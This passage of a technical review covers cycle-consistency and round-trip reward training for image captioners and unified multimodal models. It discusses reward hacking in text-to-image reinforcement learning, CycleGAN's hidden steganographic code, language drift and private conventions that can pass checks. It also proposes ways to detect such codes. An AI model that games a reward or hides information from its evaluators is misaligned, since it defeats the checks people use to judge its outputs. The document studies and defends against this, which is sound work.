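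*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained on geometry problems with GRPO, one with the real diagrams and the other with grey rectangles in their place. Tested with real diagrams, the starting model scored 17.5%. Training with diagrams added 23.8 points, and training with grey rectangles added 12.5, just over half as much. With a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain. Much of the improvement therefore didn't depend on having the diagrams during training. The 3B models still needed them at test time, since no version gained more than 5 points without them.

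Longer training could even make the model worse at finding things in an image. After 400 steps with real diagrams and a trainable image encoder, two runs scored about 44% and 45% on geometry, but their accuracy at reading the coordinates of named points in pairs of plots fell from 45.5% before training to about 41%. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, likewise found that models improved when trained on blank or mismatched images, sometimes more than with the correct images.

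R-C2 could have the same problem, because its reward also compares only final answers. If the wording of a generated question hints at the candidate answer, the model can earn the reward without using the image. Training R-C2 on blank images would show how much of its gain depends on the images, but its published experiments don't include this test. CapRL is better protected, because the captioner never sees the questions and the filter removes questions that the small model can answer without the image.

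Ye and colleagues showed that rewarding only the answer can teach a model to look at the image if the task requires it. They made plots of labelled points and asked questions such as the $x$-coordinate of the lowest point, without naming the point. They often paired a plot with a second one in which that point had moved, so the same question had a different answer. On new plots with more points than any in training, a 7B model's accuracy rose from 42.5% to 87.5%, while models trained on grey rectangles gained almost nothing. When they gave each training image a caption that contained the answer, the gain fell by nearly two thirds, even though the images and the reward were unchanged.

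## What changes when both halves of the loop are trained?

Most of the captioning methods so far train the captioner but not the image generator. Unified models can both describe and generate images, so they contain both halves of a round trip. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes three designs. Some models turn images into tokens and use one network to predict both word and image tokens. Others also use one network but produce the image by diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. In the most loosely coupled design, a vision-language model passes its internal activations to a separate diffusion model.

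A unified model can caption an image and redraw it from that caption, or draw an image from a prompt and then describe it, so each direction can provide a score for the other. Training both directions also lets the generator correct mistakes that would otherwise lower the scores of accurate captions. But unlike a frozen generator, one that is still being trained may stop using words in their ordinary meanings.

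Understanding and generation don't necessarily improve each other when they share a model. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that joint training improved understanding but worsened generation in a dense model, while in a model with separate components for text and images, it improved generation but worsened understanding. Both abilities improved when the tasks relied on the same knowledge. *What Generation Knows* (2026) notes that researchers have paid less systematic attention to using generation to improve understanding, the direction that matters for grounding.

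### ITIT and its three million pairs

An early example is ITIT, which Li, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Leveraging Unpaired Data for Vision-Language Generative Models via Cycle Consistency*. It can learn from images without captions and from text without images. Given only an image, the model writes a caption $\tilde{y}$, hides some of the image's tokens and predicts them from the caption and the visible tokens $x_M$. The loss is

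$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ \text{hidden}} \log p(x_k \mid x_M, \tilde{y})\Big].$$

Given only a text, the model generates an image and computes the probability of the original text as a description of that image. Both losses are log-probabilities, like the one in the information bound. But the visible part of the image already reveals much of the content, so the caption only has to supply the rest.

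ITIT also differentiates through the words, which the GRPO-based methods avoid. It picks the most probable word at each position, then copies the gradient for that choice to the word probabilities as if the choice had been continuous, so the gradient is approximate.

The method still needed matched examples. Half of every training batch came from about 3.3 million image-caption pairs, and the other half came from 55 million images and 55 million unrelated texts from the web. The table shows how much each part contributed to the CIDEr score (overlap with human captions) in a small version of the model.

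| Training | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Matched pairs | 23.5 |
| Matched pairs and noisy web pairs | 20.7 |
| Matched pairs and unpaired data, no loop | 28.5 |
| The same data, loop trains only the return step | 30.5 |
| The same data, loop trains both steps | 31.1 |

Most of the improvement came from the unpaired data. Training both steps instead of one added only 0.6 points. When the loop started only from images, training both steps added 1.5 points, raising the score from 24.8 to 26.3. The extra step in that comparison sends the redrawing error back to the captioner.

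ITIT's strongest result is that it nearly matched a model trained on 398 million pairs while using only 1.2 million pairs and 396.8 million unpaired examples. It scored 21.0, and the fully paired model scored 22.2. These scores don't directly measure ungrounded statements.

### CyCLeGen puts a layout in the middle

*CyCLeGen* replaces the caption with a layout, which is a list of boxes with a description of the object in each. It starts from PlanGen, a unified model with 1.5 billion parameters, and runs the loop in both directions. (Its training method shares the name CycleGRPO with Zhang and colleagues' region loop but works differently.)

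When the loop starts from an image $x$, the model predicts a layout $L'$ and draws an image $x'$ from it. When it starts from a layout $L$, the model draws an image and then predicts the layout from the drawing. The two rewards are

$$R_{und} = \mathrm{IoU}(L', L) + \mathrm{CLIP}(x', x), \qquad R_{gen} = \mathrm{IoU}(L', L) + 2\,\mathrm{HPSv2}(x').$$

HPSv2 predicts how much people will like an image. The reward $R_{und}$ updates the understanding side and $R_{gen}$ updates the generation side, although both sides share the central network. In $R_{und}$, $L$ is an annotated layout, so this direction still depends on labels, which the detector Grounding DINO produced.

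The next table compares the loop with other ways of training PlanGen. Recall measures how many of the real objects the model finds, while average precision also falls when it predicts wrong boxes. The last two columns measure whether objects in the generated images have the right colour and shape.

| Training | Average precision | Recall | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanGen | 27.66 | 51.58 | 82.69 | 85.36 |
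| Understanding only | 28.00 | 48.17 | 76.92 | 79.71 |
| Generation only | 8.41 | 17.62 | 81.83 | 84.81 |
| Both, with separate rewards | 27.83 | 51.61 | 82.45 | 86.19 |
| Both, with the loop | 28.33 | 71.05 | 84.22 | 87.02 |

Training only one half of the loop damaged the other, severely when the model trained only on generation. Training with the full loop improved both. Recall rose by 19 points while average precision rose by less than one, which suggests that many of the newly found objects had wrong or badly placed boxes. As with captions, the loop did more to reduce omissions than false claims.

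The model also became better at ordinary captioning, which the reinforcement learning didn't include. Its CIDEr score rose from 37.48 to 66.46, with a supervised warm-up accounting for 20 of those 29 points. In the warm-up, the model learned from annotated layouts and practised drawing from its own predicted layouts instead of the correct ones.

### Text as the code of an auto-encoder

An auto-encoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. *Unified Multimodal Models as Auto-Encoders* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats the caption as the compressed image. It trains with GRPO, using the CLIP similarity between the original image and its reconstruction as the reward.

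The method was applied to two unified models. In Janus-Pro, one network writes the caption and generates the image, so training changes both halves of the loop. In UniWorld, a language model writes the caption and a separate diffusion model generates the image. The diffusion model stays frozen, but training can still change the images because the language model prepares the diffusion model's input.

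Generation improved more than understanding in both models. On GenEval, which tests whether generated images follow their prompts, UniWorld rose from 84.0 to 89.0 and Janus-Pro from 80.0 to 84.3. On MMBench, a general test of understanding, UniWorld gained 1.3 points and Janus-Pro gained 1.1. On MMMU, a harder test with university-level questions, UniWorld lost 0.4 points and Janus-Pro gained 0.6. Yan and colleagues attribute the weaker gains in understanding to the generators, whose imperfect redrawings can give the captioner misleading feedback.

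On MMT-Bench, a more detailed test, a 3-billion-parameter model's gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Its overall score went from 56.3% to 56.5%, and its hallucination score from 72.5% to 72.8%. It got better at locating objects (40.3% to 47.3%) but worse at reading text (75.0% to 68.8%) and understanding documents (70.0% to 58.4%). The reward probably explains the losses, since image generators draw long passages of text poorly and CLIP similarity is not very sensitive to the exact words on a page.

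Yan and colleagues emphasise much larger gains on fine-grained tasks, such as a rise from 5% to 45% in detecting small objects and from 15% to 75% in recognising the same person in different pictures. These percentages are consistent with tests of only 20 questions each. The starting model also scored far below the 26% to 27% expected from guessing, so it may have had trouble with the answer format. Some of the gain may come from fixing that.

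Four AI judges also compared the new captions with the starting model's and preferred the new ones in 63% to 99% of comparisons. Against GPT-4o's captions, the results depended heavily on the judge, ranging from 21% to 89%. The captions also grew longer during training, which may have influenced the judges.

### Scoring a caption without drawing anything

Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multimodal Understanding and Generation with Dual Self-rewards*, avoid the similarity metric altogether. Their method, later renamed SUDER, uses the probability that the model assigns to the original image when it reads the caption. For an image of $n$ tokens, the reward is

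$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid y, x_{<i}).$$

This reward is the $\log q$ term in the information bound, divided by the number of image tokens. The model can compute it in one pass, without generating an image. In principle, it also removes the incentive to guess a cup's colour. For generated images, the reward is the probability of the original prompt given the image.

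The researchers trained Janus-Pro-7B on 5,600 prompts and 5,600 unrelated images. For each input, they paired the outputs with the highest and lowest rewards, then trained on these preference pairs with SimPO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need a frozen copy of the model. The table shows the results of training one direction or both. The colour column measures whether generated objects have the colours specified in the prompt.

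| Training | Colour in generated images | HallusionBench | LLaVA-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 37.0 | 74.0 |
| Understanding only | 53.1 | 38.9 | 81.4 |
| Generation only | 78.2 | 37.3 | 77.3 |
| Both | 77.7 | 38.9 | 81.5 |

Understanding improved, but adding generation training contributed almost nothing to it. The main benefit of training both directions was that generation no longer suffered.

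The evidence that training both halves reduces hallucination is mixed. Scores rose by 1.9 points on HallusionBench and by 7.5 on LLaVA-W, though LLaVA-W has only 60 questions. POPE, the largest and most direct of the three tests for invented objects, uses about 8,900 cases to test whether a model can tell if particular objects are in an image. The score there went from 86.8 to 86.6.

### RecA leaves out the caption

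Captions omit most of what an image shows. They rarely mention that broccoli is green, for example, and a model trained on them may draw green broccoli even when the prompt asks for yellow. Xie, Darrell and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models*, therefore take the caption out of the loop. In their method, RecA, the model receives the features that its own image encoder computes for a picture, along with a fixed instruction such as "Describe the image in detail", and learns to regenerate the picture:

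$$\mathcal{L}_{RecA} = \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(t, h(x)),\, x\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ stands for the features, $t$ for the instruction and $f_\theta$ for the unified model. The features are continuous, so ordinary gradient training works without sampling and ranking several outputs.

Training a model called Harmon with RecA for 27 GPU-hours raised its GenEval score from 72.9 to 85.7 but barely changed its understanding. Its accuracy on POPE went from 83.8 to 83.9, and its F1 score, which balances missed objects against invented ones, fell from 83.9 to 83.2. In models with a separate understanding component, RecA freezes that component, so understanding can't change at all. RecA helps models draw what a prompt describes, but it never scores descriptions, so it doesn't directly reward truthful ones.

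An experiment by Xie and colleagues shows why the amount of information in the middle of a loop matters. The model BAGEL scored 78.8 on GenEval before training. Training with features from 224-pixel versions of the images raised its score to 82.4, while training with features from 512-pixel versions raised it only to 79.2. Xie and colleagues suggest that the more detailed features let the model reconstruct pictures from low-level cues without learning much about their content.

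### When the generator makes up for the caption

Training the generator creates a new way for the score to rise. Suppose the captioner writes "a dog on a beach" for a group of photographs, 70% of which show an umbrella. A generator that has learned from ordinary captions might add an umbrella to 10% of its drawings. Photograph and drawing then agree about the umbrella in

$$0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.34$$

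of cases. If training teaches the generator to add an umbrella every time, agreement rises to 0.70, although the captions haven't changed by a word.

The captioner then gains nothing by mentioning the umbrella, as with the generator that drew every unspecified cup red. Training the generator can also remove the penalty for a false statement. If the captioner keeps writing "near the water" for dry beaches, the generator can learn to draw dry sand for that phrase. This is a gradual form of the relabelling that a frozen generator prevents.

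*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) derives when joint training leads the receiver to the wrong reading in a game with two observations and two messages. If the sender initially chooses the right message with probability $a$ and the receiver initially reads it correctly with probability $b$, this happens whenever $a + b < 1$. For example, a receiver that is initially right 60% of the time would adopt the wrong reading if the sender were initially right only 30% of the time. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) reports a similar result in another small game, where the receiver recovered some objects correctly from incorrect messages.

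These games are far simpler than a unified model, but common evaluations could miss the problem if it occurred in one. For Yan and colleagues' "unified score", a model redraws an image from its own caption. Training raised UniWorld's score from 79.0 to 86.1. Better captions could produce that gain, but so could a system that had learned to infer more from its own captions than the words convey. UniWorld's diffusion model receives the language model's activations instead of the caption's words, and these activations may carry details that the caption leaves out. A clearer test would give the captions, as plain text, to a generator that was not part of the training.

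Another way to look for lost meaning is to repeat the loop, as in the game of telephone. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) did this with GPT-4o and the image generator DALL-E 3. After five rounds, a single starting concept had disappeared or turned into something else in 26.4% of cases. If the chance of loss were the same in every round, it would be about 6% per round. In an example from Li, Bhardwaj and colleagues, a model trained without the loop lost a teddy bear's blue colour after one round, while ITIT kept it. Repetition shows whether a meaning is stable, but two halves that share a private convention could also pass a concept back and forth without losing it.

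### Freezing one half and adding pairs

Freezing one half at a time is the most direct safeguard against the two halves developing a private convention. Hong, Zhang and colleagues trained separate copies of Janus-Pro for understanding and generation. In each epoch, a pass through the training data, they froze one copy and used it to reward the other, then swapped them. Each specialist outperformed the single model on its own task. The scores don't show whether the captions kept their ordinary meanings. Both copies also change over the run, so a private convention could still develop slowly.

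*SRUM* (2025) keeps the understanding half frozen throughout training and uses it to reward the generator. Freezing this half prevents it from adapting to the generator's mistakes, but also from getting better at describing images.

Matched pairs can also tie words to their meanings. ITIT used them throughout, and its results improved with more of them. Giving CyCLeGen a supervised warm-up, rather than starting directly with reinforcement learning, raised recall from 62.91 to 71.05. Training on matched pairs before RecA's reconstruction gave a GenEval score of 89.00, compared with 85.91 for the reverse order. Mixing the two in every batch was unreliable, and on one dataset it gave 81.22, compared with 85.69 for RecA alone. These results concern image quality and layout, so they only indirectly support using matched pairs to keep captions truthful.

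### How a generator exploits its reward

A generator can also earn a high reward with bad pictures. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained a small version of Janus-Pro with several rewards and examined the resulting images. These rewards came from outside models instead of a round trip, but they resemble parts of the rewards above.

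When the reward was human appeal, as predicted by HPS, the model produced garish, oversaturated pictures that matched their prompts less well. When the reward came from a detector that checked for the requested objects, the model drew simple scenes centred on those objects, and visual quality fell. Every reward also led to distorted shapes, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

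Combining HPS with the detector helped only partly. This matters for CyCLeGen, whose generation reward combines HPSv2 with a check that the model can find the objects again. After training, objects matched the layout better, but FID, a measure of how far generated images as a group are from real ones, worsened from 13.91 to 15.62. Another measure of image quality improved, so the worse FID doesn't prove reward hacking.

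To find out why the rewards failed, Hong, Kao and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with a clean image and a visibly distorted one. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. A round trip may also miss such distortions, since an understanding half that recognises a bent racket as a racket can recover the prompt or layout perfectly.

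Their remedy is an additional reward from a vision-language model, which estimates the probability that an image has no unrealistic distortions. It needed only about 200 example images and chose the clean image in about 80% of the pairs. When they combined it with HPS and the detector, the realism score on a separate benchmark rose from 0.48 to 0.58, while the visual appeal score fell from 0.60 to 0.52.

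## Can a model pass the round trip with a hidden code?

Yes, and CycleGAN did so in 2017. Zhu and colleagues had noticed that it could restore an aerial photograph in great detail from a street map that showed almost none of that detail. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that the network was adding a faint pattern to the map, which the return network used to fill in the missing details. (Steganography means concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary.)

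### The signal in CycleGAN's maps

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps, then tested it on new photographs. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The generated map showed the roof as plain grey, but the reconstructed photograph had the dots in the right places. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other datasets.

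When they exaggerated the local contrast of a generated map, areas that had looked blank turned out to contain fine variation that a real map lacked. To find out how much the return network relied on it, they added random noise $z$ to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed:

$$V = \mathbb{E}_{x,z}\,\lVert G(F(x)+z) - G(F(x))\rVert_1.$$

Here $F$ turns the photograph $x$ into a map and $G$ turns the map back into a photograph. $V$ came close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards some fine detail, also ruined the reconstruction. Smoother noise, which changed neighbouring pixels together, had little effect. This suggests that most of the information about the photograph was in the fine variation between pixels, not in the streets and blocks that a person sees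 on the map.

Chu and colleagues also edited a tree into a grass field at two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees. Adding one of the changes to an unrelated map didn't reliably produce a tree, so the code for a tree depended on the rest of the picture.

The faint pattern resembles an adversarial example, an input changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a network produce a very different output. Chu and colleagues made such examples for the return network $G$ by picking a target photograph $x^*$, starting from an arbitrary map $y$ and adjusting its pixels to minimise $\lVert G(y) - x^*\rVert$. They could make $G$ produce the target photograph from virtually any starting map, and the adjusted map looked the same as the original.

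The cycle loss $\lVert G(F(x)) - x\rVert$ has almost the same form as the objective of an adversarial attack, so minimising it trains $F$ to produce adversarial examples for $G$. Unlike an ordinary attack, CycleGAN's training also updates the attacked network, $G$. As training went on, Chu and colleagues needed smaller changes to the map to produce a target photograph, which suggests that $G$ was becoming more sensitive to the code.

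### Why gradient training finds such a code

A street map contains much less information than a photograph. The mutual information between them can't exceed the entropy of the maps, $H(Y)$, so

$$H(X|Y) = H(X) - I(X;Y) \ge H(X) - H(Y).$$

Many photographs fit the same map, just as many fit one caption, so a photograph reconstructed from an ordinary map will usually get details such as roof colours wrong. The networks can reduce this error only by making the maps vary in ways that real maps don't, and the discriminator penalises only the variation it can detect.

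A network can hide a lot of information in an image through changes too small to see. A colour map of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 colour values. If the network either left each value alone or raised it by one brightness level, the map could store 196,608 bits, or 24 kilobytes, which is enough for a compressed photograph with the same dimensions.

Gradients make the code easy to find. By the chain rule, the cycle loss changes the weights $\theta_F$ of the outward network according to

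$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_F} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x'}\,\frac{\partial G}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_F},$$

where $x'$ is the reconstruction and $y$ is the map. The middle factor measures how a tiny change in each pixel of the map would affect the reconstruction. Training can therefore adjust every pixel in the direction that helps most, whether or not a person would see the change. The same loss also trains $G$ to respond more strongly to these changes.

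### Adding noise and comparing reconstructions

*Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* (Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko, 2019) tested two ways to discourage the hidden code. One adds faint random noise to the translated image before the return step, which destroys a faint code. The other adds a "guess discriminator", a network that receives the original image and its reconstruction in random order and learns to identify the reconstruction.

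A map of labelled regions should contain only a few colours. To measure hidden information, they replaced every pixel with the nearest permitted colour, which removed faint variation, and recorded how much the reconstruction error rose. A larger rise means the return network had relied more on the hidden signal. The table shows the results for street scenes from a video game and for aerial photographs.

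| Training | Street scenes, label accuracy | Street scenes, rise in error | Aerial photographs, label accuracy | Aerial photographs, rise in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 23.3% | 21.8 |
| With noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 24.2% | 12.3 |
| With guess discriminator | 23.7% | 11.4 | 24.1% | 7.5 |
| Supervised, with matched pairs | 40.4% | – | 30.1% | – |

Both defences removed much of the hidden signal, but label accuracy rose by only about one point. Bashkirova and colleagues also gave the cycle loss less weight in some of the defended runs, which by itself would reduce the pressure to hide information. But in the noise run on aerial photographs, they left the weights unchanged and the rise in error still fell by 44%.

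Hidden signals can appear even without a difference in information between the two collections. Bashkirova and colleagues found them when converting videos of one computer-generated actor into videos of another, where each image had exactly one counterpart. Adding noise in this task reduced the translation error from 32.5 to 22.2.

In one of their examples, the code moves into the visible part of the output. The training data included no green and white trucks. When given one, the network with the guess discriminator labelled the green part as vegetation and the white part as a building. The labels were wrong, but the return network could get the right colours from them, and its reconstruction looked roughly like the truck. Noise too faint to change the label colours wouldn't remove this kind of code.

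### StegoGAN gives the extra information its own route

Chu and colleagues suggested giving maps an extra channel for details that don't belong in the visible image. *StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to solve a different problem. Real maps have printed place names that aerial photographs lack. A network that turns photographs into maps may invent names because the discriminator learns that real maps have them.

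StegoGAN uses the trip from map to photograph and back to learn which features of a map have no counterpart in a photograph:

1. A small network gives each internal feature of the map a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means that it has no counterpart.
2. The system draws the photograph using only the features that do have counterparts.
3. It adds noise to the photograph to destroy any faint code and passes the remaining features directly to the return network.

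When the system converts a real photograph into a map during training, it takes from another map the features that have no counterpart in the photograph, such as place names. It can then satisfy the discriminator without inventing them. After training, it uses only the photograph.

Wu and colleagues tested this on French aerial photographs, using 1,000 maps with place names for training and 900 maps without them for testing. StegoGAN coloured 66.1% of map pixels within a narrow tolerance of the correct colour, compared with 15.1% for CycleGAN and 54.5% for the best other method. They also tested it on scans of healthy brains, after training with a target collection that included many scans with tumours. StegoGAN falsely added tumours to 1.1 pixels in 10,000, compared with 21.9 for CycleGAN.

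The separate route needs a limit. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalty for sending too many features along it, image quality collapsed because the system could send everything that way. Even with the penalty, the system flagged far more than the place names. On the French maps, the flagged areas covered 81% of the text, but only 26% of the flagged area was text.

### Language drift

A caption can carry a hidden code if its words change meaning, even though it has no pixels in which to hide a faint pattern. Researchers call this change language drift, and it typically appears after two stages of training. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020) describes agents that first learn to write natural language from examples, then learn to score well on a shared task. Captioners trained with a round-trip reward go through similar stages.

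*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* measured drift in a chain of two translators, French to English and then English to German. The first translator's reward was the probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, so it included no check on the English. The table gives BLEU scores (overlap with human translations). The fluency reward came from a language model trained on Wikipedia text, and the image reward measured how well the English matched a picture of the scene.

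| Training | French to English | French to German, through English |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| Second translator only | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Both translators | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Both, with fluency reward | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Both, with fluency and image rewards | 23.7 | 27.9 |

Training both translators improved the German but cut the English score by more than half. In one run, the first translator used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 sentences, although "punk" never referred to a child in the training data. The second translator had learned this new meaning and translated "punk" into the German word for "child".

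Letting the English drift added only about 2 points to the German score, since training the second translator alone had already raised it to 22.4. The fluency and image rewards reduced the drift and also produced better German.

Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds of drift. In structural drift the text stops being grammatical, as when one speaker wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. In semantic drift the text no longer describes the image correctly, as when another speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift the text may be fluent and true, but the listener interprets it differently than a person would.

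Pragmatic drift is the hardest kind of drift to detect from the text. To isolate it, Lazaridou and colleagues used the speaker that could only choose among human-written captions, and varied how much of the system could change during training. The table gives the listeners' success rates.

| Parts that training changed, besides the listener's language network | Listener trained with the speaker | People |
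|---|---|---|
| Speaker's choice of caption | 88% | 92% |
| Also the speaker's image network | 92% | 90% |
| Also both image networks | 96% | 88% |

As training changed more of the system, the listener's performance improved while people's fell slightly. Checking the captions for fluency or truth would not have revealed the problem, because every caption was written by a person and described the right image.

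### Captions trained for retrieval

Captions can stay very readable when the listener is frozen. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) trained a captioner so that a frozen CLIP model could use its caption to pick the right image out of 100. The reward was the log-probability that CLIP gave to the right image.

The captioner had learned from Conceptual Captions, a collection of image descriptions taken from web pages. Many of these descriptions make little sense away from those pages. For one picture, the human caption and the original captioner's caption were both "digital art selected for the #". After further training, the captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". The adjectives most typical of the trained captioner were mainly colours, while those most typical of the human captions included "new", "other"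 and "musical".

Dessì and colleagues then asked people to use a caption to pick the right image from ten similar ones. People succeeded 47.6% of the time with the new captions, 36.2% with the original captioner's and 42.8% with human ones. With 500 sets of images for each kind of caption, the gain over the original captioner is unlikely to be chance, but the lead over human captions is less certain. Since people could use the new captions to find the right image, the captions were not a private code between the captioner and CLIP.

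The captions could still be false. One wrongly called a cartoon avatar a bird but also mentioned its pink nose, and that detail was enough for a person to pick the right picture.

### De-Diffusion's scrambled captions

Training for reconstruction can produce much stranger text. In *De-Diffusion Makes Text a Strong Cross-Modal Interface*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a network to turn an image into 75 tokens from which a frozen image generator could redraw it. They passed gradients back through the generator by using a continuous approximation of the choice of words. They didn't train the network on captions or reward it for fluency, and they removed punctuation to make room for more content.

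Wei and colleagues call the result a "scrambled caption". For a photograph of a dog asleep in a street, the caption includes "white creamy labrador retriever lying lying resting". A reader can recognise most of the content, which suggests that the frozen generator kept many words close to their usual meanings.

But some words are misleading. The text for a photograph of a man with a teddy bear includes "tallinn salzburg church church church", although Tallinn and Salzburg are in different countries. The text for a train includes "pretoria namibia", although Pretoria is in South Africa. These names probably help the generator produce a certain style of building or landscape, but a person would read them as claims about where the picture was taken. They fit the definition of a hidden code even though the words themselves are readable.

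Wei and colleagues tested De-Diffusion's text on Stable Diffusion 2, a generator they hadn't used in training. Images generated from this text had an FID of 6.43, compared with 8.08 for images generated from human captions (lower is better). This is good evidence that the text isn't a code that works with only one generator, but FID compares groups of images, so it doesn't show that each generated image matched its original. Stable Diffusion 2 also encodes prompts with an OpenCLIP text encoder, as the training generator did, so the two may respond to odd wording in similar ways.

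Language models could also use the text. When PaLM 2-L answered questions about images from text alone, it scored 65.2% with De-Diffusion's text and 63.1% with human captions. On questions that also required outside knowledge, it did slightly better with human captions, scoring 59.0% against 57.0%.

Wei and colleagues also compared De-Diffusion with SPAE, which learns to write and decode its text codes jointly. Given one example of each of five classes, PaLM 2-L classified images correctly 97.0% of the time with De-Diffusion's text and 67.0% with SPAE's. The methods differ in other ways, but the result fits the idea that joint training produces text that is harder for other models to use.

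### How far the danger carries over to current captioners

These demonstrations all predate the vision-language models of 2025 and 2026, and they don't show whether any current captioner has developed a hidden code. We have to judge how likely that is from how the captioner's training differs from the training in these demonstrations. CycleCap is a useful case because its captions are discrete text, its image generator is frozen, and a penalty keeps the captioner close to its starting point.

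Each of these features removes part of what made CycleGAN's code effective. CycleCap passes no gradient from the generator to the captioner, so training can't calculate which change of wording would most improve the redrawing. It can only reinforce wordings that the captioner happens to write. The generator is frozen and can't learn to decode a new signal, so a choice between two phrasings helps only if the generator already draws them differently.

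But discrete text isn't enough protection by itself. The translators and most of the speakers in the drift experiments learned from scores alone, without gradients through the words, and their language still drifted.

The divergence penalty strongly discourages a code made of gibberish but only weakly discourages one made of ordinary phrases. If the captioner always picks a wording that the starting model would have picked with probability $p$, that choice adds $\log(1/p)$ to the divergence. Always picking a bizarre word that had one chance in 1,000 adds 6.9, while always picking one of two equally likely phrasings adds only 0.69.

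In a close parallel, Lazaridou and colleagues trained a captioner with a fixed listener and a divergence penalty. Reward training raised its success with that listener from 73% to 81%, while its success with people went from 78% to 75%. The drop could be due to chance, but the captioner clearly didn't improve with people as it did with the listener.

CycleCap's captions scored higher on CapsBench after training, which is some evidence against a hidden code. In this benchmark, a language model answers questions about an image using only the caption. A model that had no part in the training could therefore answer more questions correctly from the new captions. Some of the increase in reward could still have come from content that other models can't use.

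The most plausible hidden code in a current captioner is a fluent phrase that helps the generator reproduce the image without describing it accurately, as the place names in De-Diffusion's text seem to do. For example, a captioner might write "at sunset" for any photograph with warm colours, because the phrase makes the generator use them. In the region loop, the model can copy coordinates into its text, a cruder version of the problem that explicit rules can catch. The risk is greater in unified models when training changes both the captioner and the generator.

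### Checks for a hidden code

The simplest check is to have a separate language model paraphrase the caption, then have the generator redraw the image from the paraphrase. This is the text equivalent of adding noise to CycleGAN's maps. If the score depends on the particular wording rather than the meaning, it should fall. Otherwise, it should barely change.

Paraphrasing can also lose real details, so the test needs a comparison with the captioner before training. In an invented example, paraphrasing lowers the captioner's score from 0.65 to 0.64 before training and from 0.71 to 0.66 after training. Training therefore raised the score by 0.06 on the original captions but by only 0.02 on the paraphrases. The other 0.04 depended on wording or on details that the paraphrases dropped, and comparing the claims in the captions and their paraphrases would show which.

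Developers could also paraphrase every caption during training and base the reward only on the image redrawn from the paraphrase. That would remove the incentive to use codes based on wording, though it would require another model call per caption. It wouldn't remove codes based on false claims, because a faithful paraphrase of a caption that mentions Salzburg would still mention Salzburg, just as faint noise would leave the truck labelled as vegetation.

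Another check is to replace the return model with one that had no part in the training. Wang and colleagues' large-vocabulary speakers, which did little better than chance with new listeners, would fail this check. The check works best when the new model has a different text encoder and different training data, since similar models may share quirks. Dessì and colleagues suggest switching between retrievers during training, so that the captioner is less likely to adapt to any one of them.

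People can catch codes that both automatic checks miss. Lazaridou and colleagues use the gap between the trained listener's success and people's as a rough measure of pragmatic drift. But having people pick the right image isn't enough, because the caption about the bird with the pink nose passed that test. People also need to see the image and mark each statement in the caption that the image doesn't support.

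## Which false statements does the score miss, and which true ones does it punish?

A captioner can earn reward for a false statement without any hidden code, because the generator draws some captions badly and the similarity metric overlooks some differences between images. To estimate how often the round-trip score is wrong, researchers can take pairs of texts about the same image, one more accurate than the other, and count how often the more accurate text scores higher.

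Bahng and colleagues did this with 1,000 randomly chosen pairs from each of two datasets, RLHF-V and POVID. They also tested GPT-4o and the three versions of CycleReward, the network they trained on round-trip labels. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each method agreed with the dataset; guessing would give 50%.

| Method | RLHF-V | POVID |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| Raw round-trip score | 58.6 | 61.2 |
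| CycleReward, caption pairs | 63.9 | 65.6 |
| CycleReward, image pairs | 57.1 | 78.2 |
| CycleReward, combined | 66.5 | 63.8 |

The raw score did only slightly better than guessing. With 1,000 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the results don't show whether the raw score or GPT-4o is the better judge.

### Where the labels come from

Bahng and colleagues describe these labels as human preferences, but neither dataset records which of two texts people liked better.

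In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people correct the mistakes in a model's answers, then used each corrected answer as the preferred text and the original as the rejected one. On average, the corrected answers have 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, so the two texts in a pair are mostly identical. Yu and colleagues chose corrections because annotators often couldn't agree on which of two long answers was better when each had different strengths and mistakes.

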